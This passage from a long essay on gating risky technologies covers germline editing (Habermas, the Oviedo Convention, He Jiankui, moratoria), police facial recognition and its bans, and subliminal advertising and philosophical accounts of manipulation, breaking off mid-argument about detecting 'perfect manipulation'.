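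Their best answer is that some edits would widen a person's later choices. Allen Buchanan and three colleagues, in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), emphasise traits useful in almost any plan of life. Habermas agrees that a child who avoids a crippling disease has more lives open to her, so he exempts medical edits from his objection. *Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund* asks why he presumes that a child would consent to therapy but not to an enhancement that increased her autonomy. It adds that parents already decide on schooling and religion without imagining the child's consent.

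Habermas answers that parents cannot know what will benefit their child. An excellent memory can be a curse to someone who needs to forget, and high intelligence may bring envy or ceaseless ambition. He even suggests that a mild handicap might prove an advantage. But if parents can't tell whether a better memory will help, they also can't be sure that preventing many mild disorders will, and the medical exception then covers only conditions that almost anyone would want to avoid.

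The argument is therefore strongest against an edit that commits a child to her parents' particular plan, such as a career in sport, and weak against one that prevents a serious disease. Even in the strong case, the harm is not certain. If one edited child in 50 rejected her parents' choice, someone who weighs harms against benefits would ask how much the other 49 had gained. Habermas denies that parents may take that risk with another person's life. His objection is a veto on using the technology for certain purposes, but it allows the technology to be used for others.

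### A treaty that also forbids cures

The Council of Europe (1997), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already adopted a much broader rule in its Oviedo Convention, which took effect in December 1999. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to modify the genome of any descendants. It therefore forbids a safe cure that children would inherit, as well as a designed talent. Article 26 lets governments restrict many of the Convention's rights to protect public health or safety but exempts Article 13, which makes the rule a non-negotiable gate for countries that have ratified the treaty.

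The official commentary on the Convention attributes the article to a fear that people will produce individuals or whole groups with required characteristics. That objection is close to Habermas's and would survive a safe procedure, but the article goes much further and bans all heritable changes. One possible reason is that a complete ban does not require anyone to hold the line between treatment and enhancement, which Habermas himself worried would gradually shift.

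A committee re-examined Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and left it unchanged. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explains that, given both the science and the ethics, "the conditions were not met" for a change. It does not list those conditions, though the wording implies that they could be met one day. The committee also clarified that scientists may edit embryos for research, with approval, but that nobody may use those embryos for procreation. Germany and Britain never joined the Convention but prohibit heritable editing under their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

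### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to avoid infecting a child, so the edit could protect the girls only from catching the virus later in life.

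Scientists condemned the experiment, partly because nobody knew how it would affect the girls' health. He Jiankui had used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA. Hunt reports that several studies have linked such cuts in embryos to large unintended changes and possibly the loss of whole chromosomes. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

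Habermas's argument would hardly have counted against He Jiankui's edit if the edit had been safe. Habermas includes strengthening the immune system among the goals consistent with medicine, and few people would resent their parents for making them resistant to HIV. The case against He Jiankui was about safety, medical need and his disregard for oversight.

### "Broad societal consensus"

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues called in *Nature* for a moratorium, which they stressed was not a permanent ban. They wanted governments to permit no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, and suggested five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the use in a transparent evaluation and showed that it had "broad societal consensus" at home. They based their call on safety and social consent,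 and satisfying both would end the moratorium.

The condition dates from a 2015 international summit on gene editing, whose organisers called it irresponsible to proceed without such a consensus. The organisers of later summits kept the safety condition but not this one. In 2018, at the summit where He Jiankui defended his work, they proposed defining a pathway towards clinical trials. In London in 2023, they called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and listed reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight as minimum conditions. They described public debate as important but did not require agreement.

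Consensus is hard to use as a gate because nobody has said how to measure it. Lander and his colleagues left governments to judge whether it exists, though they meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. A government that wants to proceed could declare a consensus on little evidence, while a determined minority could deny indefinitely that one exists. Gizmodo's *When will genetically modifying our children go mainstream* raises this problem by asking how anyone would know that society was ready.

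A consensus requirement is a veto in one respect, since medical benefits, however large, cannot replace public agreement. But the public may agree because of those benefits, so the weighing still happens, but with more people involved.

Habermas doubts that agreement could settle the question of enhancement. A democracy that prescribed traits for everyone's children would invade its citizens' private lives. If it only permitted parents to choose, the parents would remain responsible for a choice the child never agreed to. The children, who would be most affected, could not take part in either decision.

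### The ten-year halt and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. One of them, the ISCT (2025), cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of uses as other therapies advance, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures. Members of these organisations make some of the alternative therapies, so they have a commercial interest in the second reason, though that does not make it wrong.

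Most couples who might consider editing could instead test their embryos and implant a healthy one. A parent with one copy of a dominant mutation passes it to half of their embryos on average, so a clinic that tests five has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one without it. Testing cannot help when every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have sickle cell disease, but such couples are rare.

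But finding a healthy embryo does not guarantee a baby. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who has a hereditary condition that leads to bowel cancer and had most of her large intestine removed at 13. After repeated rounds of IVF, she and her husband obtained one healthy embryo, but she miscarried. They have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to correct such mutations, and donated three affected embryos to it.

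Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, argues that if editing can be proven safe and could help hundreds of millions of people, it would be unethical not to pursue it. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 over a dispute between its founders. Preventive, a San Francisco company, is also working on embryo editing. In response to such companies, the three organisations reaffirmed their call in November 2025. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready.

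The safety objection may weaken. Hunt reports two studies from 2026 in which scientists edited human embryos with base editing, a technique that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a UCLA biologist who was not involved in the work, considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier but now sees it as a future possibility for treating disease. Scientists still see major obstacles to editing viable embryos safely.

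The proposed end date for the moratorium has also moved later. Lander's five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024, and the ten-year one proposed in 2025 would end in 2035. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) opposes any use for "at least the next 10 years", or until at least 2036. Smith and Hunt also want the moratorium to last until robust ethical, legal and global governance is in place, a condition with no set date.

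Safety and better governance would not satisfy some opponents. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, told NPR that she fears a future of mass-produced, genetically engineered people. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, believes the companies' real business is improving babies. Tie denies that Origin has this aim, but other companies already screen embryos for height and IQ. The worry that cures will lead to enhancement is a prediction, and it is a reason to ban cures only if no rule could allow them while preventing enhancement.

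About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing by law. In the United States, Congress bars the FDA from considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban dates from 2015 and is part of the agency's annual budget law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The clause contains no reason for the ban and no condition for lifting it. Tie hopes that enough safety data will persuade Congress to drop the ban, which it could do by passing a budget without the clause. To allow heritable editing, the countries in the Oviedo Convention would have to amend the treaty or leave it. Patients don't have to wait for either change, and R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, expects some to travel to clinics in countries with looser rules.

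## Facial recognition and the case for banning an accurate system

Critics of facial recognition have more evidence than Habermas, who had to imagine how a designed child would feel about her genes. Police forces already scan crowds with the software, and lawmakers in several places have tried to stop them. In good conditions, it now errs so rarely that its mistakes are no longer a general argument for banning it. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor quoted earlier, argue that the accurate system is the one to fear. Their argument is much stronger against scanning everyone in a crowd than against looking up one suspect in a recorded crime. Most bans that lawmakers have passed contain exceptions, and several have since been loosened or have lapsed.

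### Three uses and their errors

One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a whole database, which is how police identify someone filmed by a shop's security camera. Live scanning repeats that search for everyone who walks past a camera, usually against a watchlist of wanted people, so it has to measure every face even though most are not on the list.

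The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit and counts two kinds of error. A false positive matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of the same person. Operators set a threshold for how similar two faces must be, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Patrick Grother of NIST contrasts a false negative on a phone, which means the user has to try again, with a false positive in a one-to-many search, which puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

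Even middling algorithms now do well at verification. An algorithm that ranked 112th on a test with border photographs missed 1.08% of genuine matches at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For one-to-many search, ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for software from the Japanese company NEC. At that setting, when the person searched for is not in the database, one search in a thousand returns somebody else. The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims to have cut its errors on a border test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

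Police often search with worse images than those in NIST's tests, many of which are portraits or mugshots. A security camera may catch a blurred face from above. Even with better images, NIST found in 2019 that a human had to decide in at least 5% of cases, because the right person often came first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. Many police searches also set no minimum score for a match. The software returns the most similar faces it can find, so if the culprit is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

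Live facial recognition in London has produced few false alarms. The Metropolitan Police used it to arrest 962 people in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The force's annual report lists about 3.1 million faces scanned and just over 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed. The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest, and the system worked as intended for nearly all of those people.

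The gaps between groups are largest for false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on poor photography, such as bad lighting for dark skin, while false positives occur even in pristine pictures because some faces resemble each other. Searching a large database can magnify the gap. If a search makes *N* separate comparisons, each with a probability *p* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

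1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the chance of wrongly matching two faces is one in a million, a search of 10,000 faces has about a 1% chance of producing at least one false match. If the error rate is ten times higher for one group and the database holds only that group, the chance rises to about 9.5%. Some algorithms do not search this way, so NIST has to measure their differences in error rates between groups directly.

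Not every algorithm has a large gap in error rates between demographic groups. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports that NIST found more false positives for African American women in one-to-many searches, but also found that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* reports that the gap can also depend on the threshold, with at least six leading algorithms producing more false positives for Black men than for white men at one setting and fewer at another.

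British police have nevertheless kept using a poor system. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software they use to search recorded images and found that, at one setting, it produced false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces were still using an algorithm they knew to be worse for ethnic minorities, and that some officers treated its scores as certain. Inaccuracy is therefore still a reason to object to particular systems and careless officers, but the Home Office can answer much of this objection by buying better software, which it plans to offer forces from 2027.

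Xiang (2022) notes in *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* that reducing bias in facial recognition can mean collecting large numbers of people's images, which conflicts with protecting their privacy.

### Hartzog and Selinger's argument for a ban

In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), Hartzog and Selinger compared the technology to the Trojan horse. They argued that people will welcome it because it replaces passwords and finds photographs of their children at summer camp, and that governments will then have a tool of control that citizens helped to install.

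The argument for a ban starts from obscurity, the protection people get when information about them is hard to find or piece together. The US Supreme Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" in 1989, when it held that a criminal record compiled on one computer threatens privacy more than the same facts scattered through courthouse files. People in the street have similar protection. Hundreds of strangers may see a woman enter a clinic, but few could name her or say where she went the day before. Creative Good's *Facial recognition is already here* quotes a newspaper article in which Hartzog and Selinger say facial recognition software overcomes the biological limit on how many people anyone can recognise.

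People can't easily hide from facial recognition. Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, contrast faces with fingerprints. A camera can capture a whole crowd from a distance without anyone knowing, and a covered face attracts more suspicion than gloves do. When masks raised error rates to between 5% and 50% during the pandemic, companies quickly began adapting their software. Governments also already hold driving-licence and passport photographs that can be searched. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs but only 145 million fingerprint records.

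Hartzog's prediction that benign uses will lead to mass surveillance rests partly on habit. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which he and Selinger wrote with Johanna Gunawan, describes how small intrusions accustom people to being watched. Face recognition once belonged to science fiction, but by 2024 people were using it to unlock phones and board flights. American law may speed up the process. Constitutional protection against searches depends partly on how much privacy society considers reasonable to expect, so courts may protect less as people come to expect less. By 2026 Hartzog and Selinger were calling their view a soft form of determinism. They think an inviting technology, human nature and institutional incentives make some outcomes much more likely, though they deny that the future is fixed.

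Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that letting people opt in would not solve the problem, because individuals can't foresee the risks and consent leaves out the interest everyone shares in remaining obscure. When Facebook began asking users for permission, Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition*, gave the company some credit but called its idea of autonomy superficial. Consent makes even less sense for live scanning, because the camera must scan a passer-by before it can recognise her as someone who has refused.

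Selinger and Hartzog conclude that there is "no future in which we are, on whole, better off" with the technology. This too is a forecast, so large enough benefits would prove it wrong. The federal bill they supported in 2020, which Congress never passed, also fell short of a veto. It would have barred federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress authorised it by law, and withheld some funds from states and cities that did not impose similar limits.

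### Bambauer's reply

In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, the law professor Jane Bambauer defends police use of facial recognition to search for suspects in crime footage and for people with outstanding warrants. She argues that a society can reduce crime, punishment or surveillance only by tolerating more of at least one of the other two. The United States relies on harsh sentences because it catches so few offenders. By her estimate, about 20% of violent incidents and about 7% of property crimes lead to a prosecution. The likelihood of being caught affects crime more than the length of the sentence does, so better detection would let legislators shorten sentences without increasing crime.

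She also thinks the alternatives open to police are worse. Detectives who follow a suspect or question informants learn a great deal about his lawful private life, while a face search reveals little beyond his identity. The search starts from evidence of a crime instead of an officer's hunch, and if it points to a rich or well-connected person, the police will find the lead harder to ignore. An officer who expects to find a fleeing suspect again has less reason to use force. Bambauer puts the software's false-match rate below 10% in the field, compared with 20% or more for eyewitnesses at a line-up.

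That comparison favours the software too much. A line-up contains a few people, one of whom the police already have some reason to suspect. A search of millions of faces picks out the people who look most like the culprit, so an innocent match is likely to resemble him closely. An eyewitness asked to confirm the match may then repeat the software's mistake.

Bambauer would deal with the remaining dangers by limiting use. Legislators could confine searches to serious crimes, and stadium cameras could identify only people wanted for those crimes. She expects the courts to stop governments from recording everyone's movements, because in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court restricted police access to long-term phone-location records. An appeals court also ruled against Baltimore's programme of filming the whole city from the air.

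She concedes in a footnote that using face recognition for mass surveillance, or to pursue someone police already suspect, lacks the benefits she describes. Her defence therefore covers a narrower practice than the one Hartzog and Selinger fear most, and they disagree with her about whether it would stay narrow. Her larger bargain also depends on legislators shortening sentences, which she admits she doesn't know how to bring about, so a city could buy the cameras without sentences ever being shortened.

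### Does one use lead to the next?

A face recognition system built for ordinary policing can be used against dissenters. Moscow installed one in its metro, and in 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures posted online and appear to have used live recognition to find him on the metro a few days later. A court fined him for demonstrating without giving prior notice. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using the technology against a peaceful protester had violated his rights.

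Russia had few of the checks that Bambauer relies on, but watchlists have also grown in Britain. Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report* says that the civil liberties group Liberty and The Times found about 1,600 instances of children aged 12 to 18 on live watchlists. Some of those children may have been missing or in danger, so the figure shows wider use but doesn't prove that every use was wrong.

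The claim that harmless uses make police use unstoppable has weaker support. Apple started selling phones that unlock by face in 2017, and American cities began banning police use two years later. Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion people's face templates, though its parent company brought face matching back in 2024 to catch fraudulent adverts. American lawmakers who loosened their rules mostly did so after violent crime rose in 2020 and 2021, and fear of crime explains the timing better than familiarity with phones does.

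Familiarity could still have slow effects that a few years of evidence would miss. But the record so far gives more reason to worry about expanding police use than about phones, and it supports a strict limit on the police better than the total ban Hartzog and Selinger want.

### Evidence that surveillance changes behaviour

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear being watched. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013 gave researchers a way to look for this effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, published the best-known study in 2016. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 Wikipedia articles whose subjects matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban".

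He used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and tests whether the level or the slope changes afterwards. Views had been rising before June 2013, then dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept declining. Sets of less sensitive articles showed no comparable drop.

The study counts views, so it can't show why readers stayed away. News also drives traffic to articles about terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have inflated the figures just before the disclosures. The drop remained after Penney removed an article on Hamas whose traffic had spiked during fighting in Gaza. But the study examines a single event and has no comparison group of readers unaffected by it, so other explanations are possible.

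Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the effect of the same disclosures using Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Similar results from two sources of data are less likely to be a coincidence. But both sources cover only reading and searching, and people may react differently to cameras.

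There is less research on cameras. In a 2019 survey of about 1,100 people for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. Such predictions are weak evidence of what people will do, as with the shoppers who said they would avoid milk from treated cows. In an Australian experiment published in 2024, Kiley Seymour and colleagues tested 54 people, some of whom knew that cameras were monitoring them. The monitored group became aware of faces almost a second faster than the others. That suggests greater vigilance, but the researchers did not test whether anyone gave up a lawful activity.

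The most direct evidence about face recognition and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists combined records of police purchases with records of unrest. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest, and later protests became less likely. Fine weather usually makes protests more common, but this effect was weaker where police had bought more of the technology. The decline in protest could come from fear or from police stopping organisers before anyone gathers. In either case, people lost some of their power to act on their judgements because the system worked.

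The threat of being identified does not always keep people from protesting. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The Budapest march that June still drew well over 100,000 people by most estimates, the largest crowd in its history, and the police later said they would not penalise those who attended. The threat itself brought some people out. A large crowd also makes individual punishment less likely, but people visiting a clinic or meeting a journalist do not have that protection.

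### American bans and how they loosened

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own departments, including the police, to use face recognition. The ban applied regardless of how accurate the technology was. It did not cover private companies or federal agencies, and a city has no power over the latter. The first version was so broad that it covered city employees' iPhones, and within months the supervisors amended it to let staff keep the phones if they did not use the face-unlocking feature.

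Police got round the ban by asking other agencies to run searches, much as the officers who arrested Nijeer Parks had done. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had requested at least five such searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The city's police department said the requests had broken the city's rules. In Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, officers had obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. A gate on use is therefore weak unless someone also checks the requests police make to other agencies.

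In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which lets police try out a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors approve a policy for it. Civil liberties groups warned that this weakened the oversight system that included the 2019 ban.

New Orleans loosened its rules more openly. The city banned face recognition in 2020, but in 2022, after a sharp rise in killings, the council allowed searches in investigations of violent crime. The Washington Post found in 2025 that police were receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, even though the council had permitted only searches for particular suspects. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

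Virginia replaced a near-ban with an accuracy test. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission from the state. A year later it permitted software that scores at least 98% accuracy in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The new gate screens out software that would do harm by failing, but it would admit a perfect system, which the earlier rule would have blocked. California's temporary ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

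An older federal ban had a similar weakness, because it abolished a programme and an office but let other agencies keep much of the capability. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a programme to search records of travel, purchases and communications for patterns that might reveal terrorists. It also funded research on recognising people at a distance by their faces and gait. The programme's name and scale alarmed both parties, and in 2003 Congress cut off the money and closed the office that ran it. But it made an exception for tools used in foreign intelligence, with details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that some of the main projects had moved to a research group housed at the NSA, where they continued under new names.

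### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but member states' governments wanted to keep some police uses.

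Police may look for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state can use these exceptions only if it passes its own law, which may be stricter.

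The article forbids most live scanning outright. For the uses it allows, police must weigh the harm of not using the system against the effect on the rights of everyone scanned. Each use also needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police may start scanning without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data.

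The ban also leaves out later searches of recorded footage, which police may run under looser conditions, and the Act exempts national security entirely. Hungary's law on Pride marches tests the boundary between live and later identification. Attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes, so live identification of marchers would be illegal. A later search of photographs might be lawful under this article, but critics argue that Hungary's system works quickly enough to count as live.

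Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage, which is how Clearview AI built its database. This ban is closer to a veto because it has no exceptions for serious crime or missing children. Lawmakers were more willing to ban one way of collecting face images than to ban every use of live recognition.

### Britain's choice to regulate

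British police have used live face recognition for a decade without a law written for it. In 2019 a committee of MPs called for a halt to trials until there was a proper legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *UK Science and Technology Committee calls for pause of live facial recognition*. The following year the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, after which forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology. The court ruled as it did partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

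*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists scanning people's faces in public without consent among the practices affecting human rights that the committee had heard about. The committee wants an AI law that bans "the most dangerous uses". Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says the proposed prohibitions include the "inappropriate" use of biometric data, with details to follow a public consultation. Until somebody defines "inappropriate", the prohibition could be anything from a ban on live scanning to a ban on misusing it.

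The government has chosen to regulate. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), it promises a law requiring deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that police scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. That condition is easy to meet in the centre of a large city. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, but a force that follows them could scan any number of people. The government is also paying to triple the number of camera vans.

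The Home Office supports its case with a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests in six months. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the arrests are better evidence of a benefit than the fall in crime.

It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. In the other 79 cases, the software apparently identified the right person, but police had no grounds for an arrest. Many people will think those stops worthwhile given the seven arrests. A more accurate system would not have prevented the 79 stops, and with a longer watchlist it would produce more.

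William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, says live facial recognition conflicts directly with rights to privacy and peaceful assembly. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he still supports the government's plan because he thinks legislation and safeguards can reduce the risks. He expects the technology to spread to existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. He also complains that the plan does not specify how to measure necessity and proportionality, or who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable.

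Some campaigners are also negotiating over conditions. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the government a list of "minimum, necessary" protections in June 2026. Big Brother Watch accepts that there may be a place for searches of recorded images if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached parliament by mid-November 2026.

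## Manipulation: from subliminal advertising to the EU AI Act

Surveillance can make people afraid to act on their judgements, whereas manipulation changes the judgements themselves. Lawmakers have long banned subliminal advertising without requiring proof of harm, even though it barely works. The EU's AI Act bans many more manipulative techniques, but only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A system that manipulates people but leaves them content may therefore be legal.

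### Vicary's popcorn experiment

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, called a press conference about an experiment in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that he claimed to have spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, too briefly for anyone to read. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary announced that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. His press release put the audience at 45,699 people, according to Rogers (1992).

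Nobody could check these figures because Vicary never published the study in a scientific journal. It also had no control group, so even a real rise in sales might have come from hot weather or a hungrier crowd. In January 1958 he flashed his popcorn message to members of Congress, officials and reporters. First Things' *Eat Popcorn* quotes a trade magazine's remark that it was odd to go to see something that nobody is supposed to see.

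Other researchers failed to reproduce the result. In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data "to be meaningful", according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising*. Some later writers report that he confessed to inventing the results.

By then the claim had caused an outcry. Mind Power News' *Subliminal Advertising May Work After All* (2009) lists Britain, Australia and the United States as countries that banned the practice, though the US Congress never passed a ban. British law requires the broadcasting regulator to prevent broadcasters from using techniques that could influence people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told broadcasters in 1974 that subliminal messages were contrary to the public interest, after a television advertisement for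 a children's game had flashed the words "Get it". The European Community banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989, and the EU's current broadcasting directive keeps that ban.

Controlled experiments have since found small effects under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna flashed words related to thirst and found that this made an advertisement aimed at thirst more persuasive, but only to people who were already thirsty.

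In one experiment in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) had 61 volunteers look for a lower-case b in strings of capital Bs while the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice", the name of an iced tea, or a control word. The volunteers then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water that was about as well known. The subliminal brand name made people choose the tea more often only if they were thirsty. Bermeitinger and colleagues concluded that such messages work when they match a need people already have, such as a tired person's wish to concentrate.

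Even that result is shaky. When other researchers tried to repeat it, an experiment with 230 people gave some hints of an effect, but a follow-up designed to make 146 people as thirsty as possible found none. According to the British Psychological Society, a simple warning can protect people from the hidden message, at least in the laboratory. None of this work shows an effect close to the one Vicary claimed, which was a rise of more than half in a cinema's popcorn sales.

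Lawmakers therefore seem to have banned the technique because of what it would mean if it worked, even though it barely did. The British wording supports that reading, since it covers techniques that exploit the possibility of unnoticed influence, so broadcasters can't defend themselves by showing that a message had no effect. The FCC had another reason. It objected to subliminal messages "whether effective or not" because the broadcaster intends to deceive, and an attempt to deceive can be wrong even if it fails.

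The broadcasting bans work as vetoes, since a good cause does not excuse a hidden message. Advertisers gave up a technique of little value, much as American shoppers lost little when Congress banned carcinogenic colourings. The bans show that lawmakers will forbid a form of influence without proof that it works, but they are poor evidence that lawmakers would forbid one that earned companies a lot of money.

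### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what manipulation is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

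On the first account, a persuader appeals to a person's reasoning and a manipulator bypasses it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine. But most everyday manipulation still depends on the victim's reasoning. A politician who quotes scripture only to win religious votes relies on voters to draw a conclusion from it. Expanding the account to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because dressing well for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

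Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a variant that defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator influences people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, whereas a persuader can explain what she is doing and still succeed. This definition covers subliminal messages and many online techniques, but not a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, since they know what she is doing.

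Trickery means getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into unwarranted suspicion of his wife. A persuader, in contrast, offers reasons he thinks are good. Nagging is also a problem for the trickery account of manipulation, because it need not involve a trick.

The pressure account explains nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, though he doubts it is the best course. A persuader would have left him free to refuse without penalty. But Iago attaches no such penalty to Othello's refusal, so pressure alone can't explain every case.

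Some philosophers count influence as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure, which covers the examples but does not explain what they have in common. Michael Klenk rejects the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and has proposed that manipulators are careless, in that they want their influence to work but do not care whether it gives people good reasons. That describes software that selects whatever keeps people watching, even if it involves no lies and its users know what it is doing.

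### Perfect manipulation

Perfect manipulation is influence that people cannot detect and whose result they endorse. Nobody has shown that any person or machine can do this reliably, and the persuasion researchers have measured in AI systems falls well short of it. The idea still matters for a deployment gate because companies and regulators rely on users to report problems, and those reports become less informative as manipulation improves.

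Consent that a person gives after an influence has begun may be a product of that influence, so earlier consent is better evidence. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit knows what he will attempt and why. Nobody can give that kind of consent to an influence a company has not disclosed, and a line about "personalisation" in the terms of service discloses very little.

People can complain only if they notice a problem and connect it to the system. The target of perfect manipulation does neither, so a regulator would receive no complaints whether the system was honest or perfectly manipulative.

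Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why satisfaction surveys fail too. Suppose a regulator suspects a service of manipulating its users and asks one of them whether she is satisfied. If she says yes, then

odds after = odds before × P(satisfied | manipulated) / P(satisfied | not manipulated)

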